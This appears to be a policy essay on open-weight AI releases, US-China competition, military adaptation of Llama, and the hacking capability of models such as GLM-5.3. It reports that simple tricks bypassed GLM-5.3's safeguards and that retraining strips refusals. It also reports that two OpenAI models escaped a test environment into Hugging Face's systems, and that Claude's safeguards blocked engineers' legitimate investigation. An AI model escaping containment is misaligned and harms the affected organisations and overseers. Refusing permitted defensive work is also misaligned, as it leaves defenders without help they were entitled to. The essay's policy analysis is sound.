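A lag in months doesn't fully measure how much a release helps a rival. A model well behind the frontier may still have a design that rivals want, so it could save a lab more time than the table suggests. A lab's lag also varies by ability. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put Z.ai about four months behind in hacking, compared with about six overall. A rival may also already be learning from the leader's closed models through distillation, in which case the released weights add less.

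### What armies did with Llama

The best-known military use of an American open model became public in November 2024. Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a system meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. In their June 2024 paper, they described training it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model. They claimed it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this. In another paper, two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

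Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban in China. Meta said that a single outdated version of Llama was irrelevant, given how much China was spending on AI. A few days later it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, making an exception to the ban.

Meta's reply was self-interested but probably right about ChatBIT. By June 2024 the researchers could have used one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead, so Llama saved them little or nothing. It might have saved them more a year earlier, when it was the best free model available. Reuters later found that Chinese military tenders from 2025 named DeepSeek's models, so the army, like the commercial labs, no longer needed an American base model.

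A country's own forces benefit from open models too. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Dahlgren (2024) argued that limits on open models could affect the American defence industry. Open models could give the Pentagon more suppliers to choose from and systems that are easier to maintain. Armed forces can also run the weights on a closed network, where no supplier can switch them off.

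### What hackers can do with an open model

Like an army that trains no models of its own, hackers can use a released model immediately, and many of them have no lab that would supply one.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far open models trail closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, and the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The institute also ran longer tests in simulated company networks. One was a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

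The simulated networks had nobody defending them, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would do against a well-guarded company. But the open models were cheap to run. At list prices, a long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. V4-Pro was much worse at hacking on the long tests, however, and the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step.

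Z.ai announced its next, stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time for safety tests with selected security partners, then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

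Less than two weeks after that, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack on its own, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted its own first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

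The bypass rates probably matter less than they seem to, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and AISI found that this is often easy. Better refusals would mostly have slowed down attackers who didn't know how to retrain the model. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen describe other protections in GLM-5.3, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but critics told them that these are hard to enforce once others can alter the model.

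Openness also helps people who defend computer systems. Z.ai argued this for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have such tools too. In one case, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its engineers first asked Claude to help them investigate, but Claude's safeguards blocked much of the work because it looked like hacking. They then used a version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

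A closed developer could fix that problem by giving known defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for registered organisations. But that access takes time to arrange, and a small firm under attack may not have that time.

None of these tests measures how many real attacks open models have caused. Hackers attack companies everywhere, so Z.ai and China bear only a small share of the damage and have less reason to be careful than would be best for the world as a whole. Beijing would presumably be more cautious about open releases if hackers used GLM-5.3 against Chinese banks.

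### The American argument of 2026

The debate in Washington was more about Chinese models that Americans were using than American models that China might use. It began in mid-July because Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs it suspected of distillation. The White House was leaning towards banning particular models rather than all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

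The industry letter of 24 July, which doesn't mention China, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Its signatories argued that open weights spread AI to more businesses, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They wanted public investment in computing power for start-ups and researchers, and shared datasets and testing tools. They also asked officials not to treat ordinary distillation as theft, while accepting that companies may need protection against unlawful copying.

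Most of the signatories had something to gain. Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' open models, and Nvidia sells the chips they run on. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese models. Many of the smaller companies would like OpenAI and Anthropic to lose some of their market power. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the signatories say much less about attackers than about customers.

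OpenAI's position is unclear. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness", but wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. The company hasn't explained how the framework would work. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that having more models is good, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI signed the letter that weekend, but on 17 August Brockman publicly warned about open models with hacking skills near the frontier.

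These statements are compatible if OpenAI supports weak open models and wants controls on strong ones. That would also suit its business, since it sells its strongest models and gives away a weaker one. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, think such safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that didn't sign, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good.

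Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks open release is irrelevant to that, because the most dangerous model may be one a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that act against their users' intentions. He argues that open weights could increase these risks, but that banning American companies from using such models would not reduce them, because terrorists and criminals don't usually operate through legitimate American businesses.

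Instead of a ban, he wants tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his proposals are partly self-interested too. But they do fit his view of China as a follower with skilled engineers and too few chips.

Amodei and the signatories disagree most clearly about whether wide access favours defenders. The signatories think more people with good tools will find and fix more flaws. Amodei suspects that in biology wide access will favour attackers, who might quickly make a dangerous virus from easily available materials, while a vaccine takes years at best to develop and distribute. He wants testing to settle the question, and he is probably right that the answer differs between software and biology. A software company can sometimes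 repair a flaw in a day, and it can find the flaw with the same model the attacker uses.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, doubts that withholding a model achieves much. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. The institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, soon got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models together. But those firms knew there was something to find because Mythos had already found flaws in the programs, an advantage that a hacker starting from nothing wouldn't have had.

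GLM-5.3 is better evidence on how long withholding a model works. It arrived about four months after Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues describe both models as strong at building complete attacks. In May, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, which now looks a little too long. The restriction gained a few months, which seem to have been useful because organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in that time.

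R Street also thinks restrictions push foreign users towards China. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and publicly lamented the restriction, and the Anthropic models stayed down for 18 days. R Street expects developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi to choose whatever stays available, and wants a strong American open ecosystem that neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off.

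Brookings also opposes a ban on Chinese models and wants better American ones. It compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese cars did well elsewhere. The comparison is reasonable for users, but a ban on models would harm American engineers more than the tariffs do, because engineers can download Chinese models and study them for free, which they can't do with cars. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who had advised the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

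Other think tanks pay more attention to China's strategy. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams 2026, CSIS) warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen 2026, RAND) recommends more support for American open models, incentives for permissive licences, and adjusted export controls. A piece published on 17 August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring them. It argues that the United States should "go on offense" and weaken the Chinese companies that make the models.

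CNAS and RAND recommend policies for different followers. Weakening Chinese labs would slow a country that can already make its own models. An American open model would do little to slow China, but it could win over countries that can't make their own. Just Security argues that a strategy of denying China technology can't prevent the spread of Chinese models. That is plausible, because export controls don't give an Indonesian company an alternative to Qwen.

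### Four ways to release

A company or government can release a model immediately, release it after a delay, release only smaller models, or keep everything closed. The best choice depends on who will use the model and what they would do without it.

Immediate release is right if the followers that matter can't build the next generation of models, would otherwise build on a rival's model, and have no dangerous use for this one. Most ministries that adapt models for a local language meet these conditions. If a rival lab can learn from the weights, immediate release does the releasing country little harm only if an equally good model is already free.

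Delaying a release works against a rival lab if the delay is at least as long as the lab's lag, which is seven months in the worked example. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would save the rival almost as much as an immediate release. Z.ai's delay was meant instead to give defenders time to prepare. That works only if defenders have access to the model while everyone else waits, and can fix the flaws it finds within two weeks. AISI sees the whole gap between closed and open models as preparation time of this kind, and that gap is getting shorter.

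A country can win many foreign users by publishing only its smaller models, which get most of the downloads and suit followers who want them for everyday work. A frontier lab would gain little ability from a small model, though it might still learn from the design. An army could gain more. Brookings points out that a search and rescue drone needs a model it can run on board, without waiting for a distant data centre. An armed drone does too. Publishing small models is therefore the safe choice only if the rival army already has good ones, as China's does.

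Withholding a model is right if the follower can't get anything comparable elsewhere and either has the chips and skill to learn from the weights or has a hostile use for them. The developer must also be able to keep the model secret. If spies can steal it or a lab can distil it within a few months, withholding gains only those months, and the country still loses the foreign users an open release might have attracted.

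Governments and researchers are starting to mix these options. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how open each release should be by carefully assessing its risks. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards something similar, with free release of basic models, a security review for frontier ones and domestic use only for the most sensitive. These systems depend on good tests, but The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that officials can't reliably measure dangerous abilities yet, and that a model they wrongly approve will spread worldwide.

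### Dependence or giveaway?

Two common arguments about open release are that it makes foreign users dependent on the releaser and that it gives away the releaser's secrets. These can't both be fully true of the same follower, because a country that learns enough from released weights to make the next generation itself no longer needs the releaser.

An American can consistently fear that Chinese models will make Indonesia dependent and that American models would help China improve its own, because China has labs that can pretrain models and Indonesia has none near the frontier. It is harder to argue that Chinese models are making the United States dependent, because American labs can study Kimi just as Chinese labs studied Llama, and American labs have many more chips.

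Open release attracts foreign users and helps rivals only if the released model is better than anything else that is free. Otherwise users have no special reason to choose it, and rivals have nothing to learn from it. The best free models are now Chinese, so the United States would find it hard to attract users without also helping Chinese labs. The further ahead an American open model was, the more foreign users it would attract and the more time it could save Chinese labs, up to the length of its lead.

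An open American model that equalled the best Chinese one would give Chinese labs almost no help, but could still win customers who would rather not depend on China. Amazon's Ergo is not as good as the best Chinese model. The United States could therefore publish considerably better open models than it does now without helping Chinese labs much, unless the weights contained a design those labs hadn't seen.

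Comparing each release with what is already free can miss gradual gains, though. If each of ten releases is only two weeks better than the last, every developer can truthfully say its own model changed little, but hackers still end up with a model five months better. DeepSeek's release policy handles this better than most, because even a small improvement on the strongest open model needs its committee's approval.
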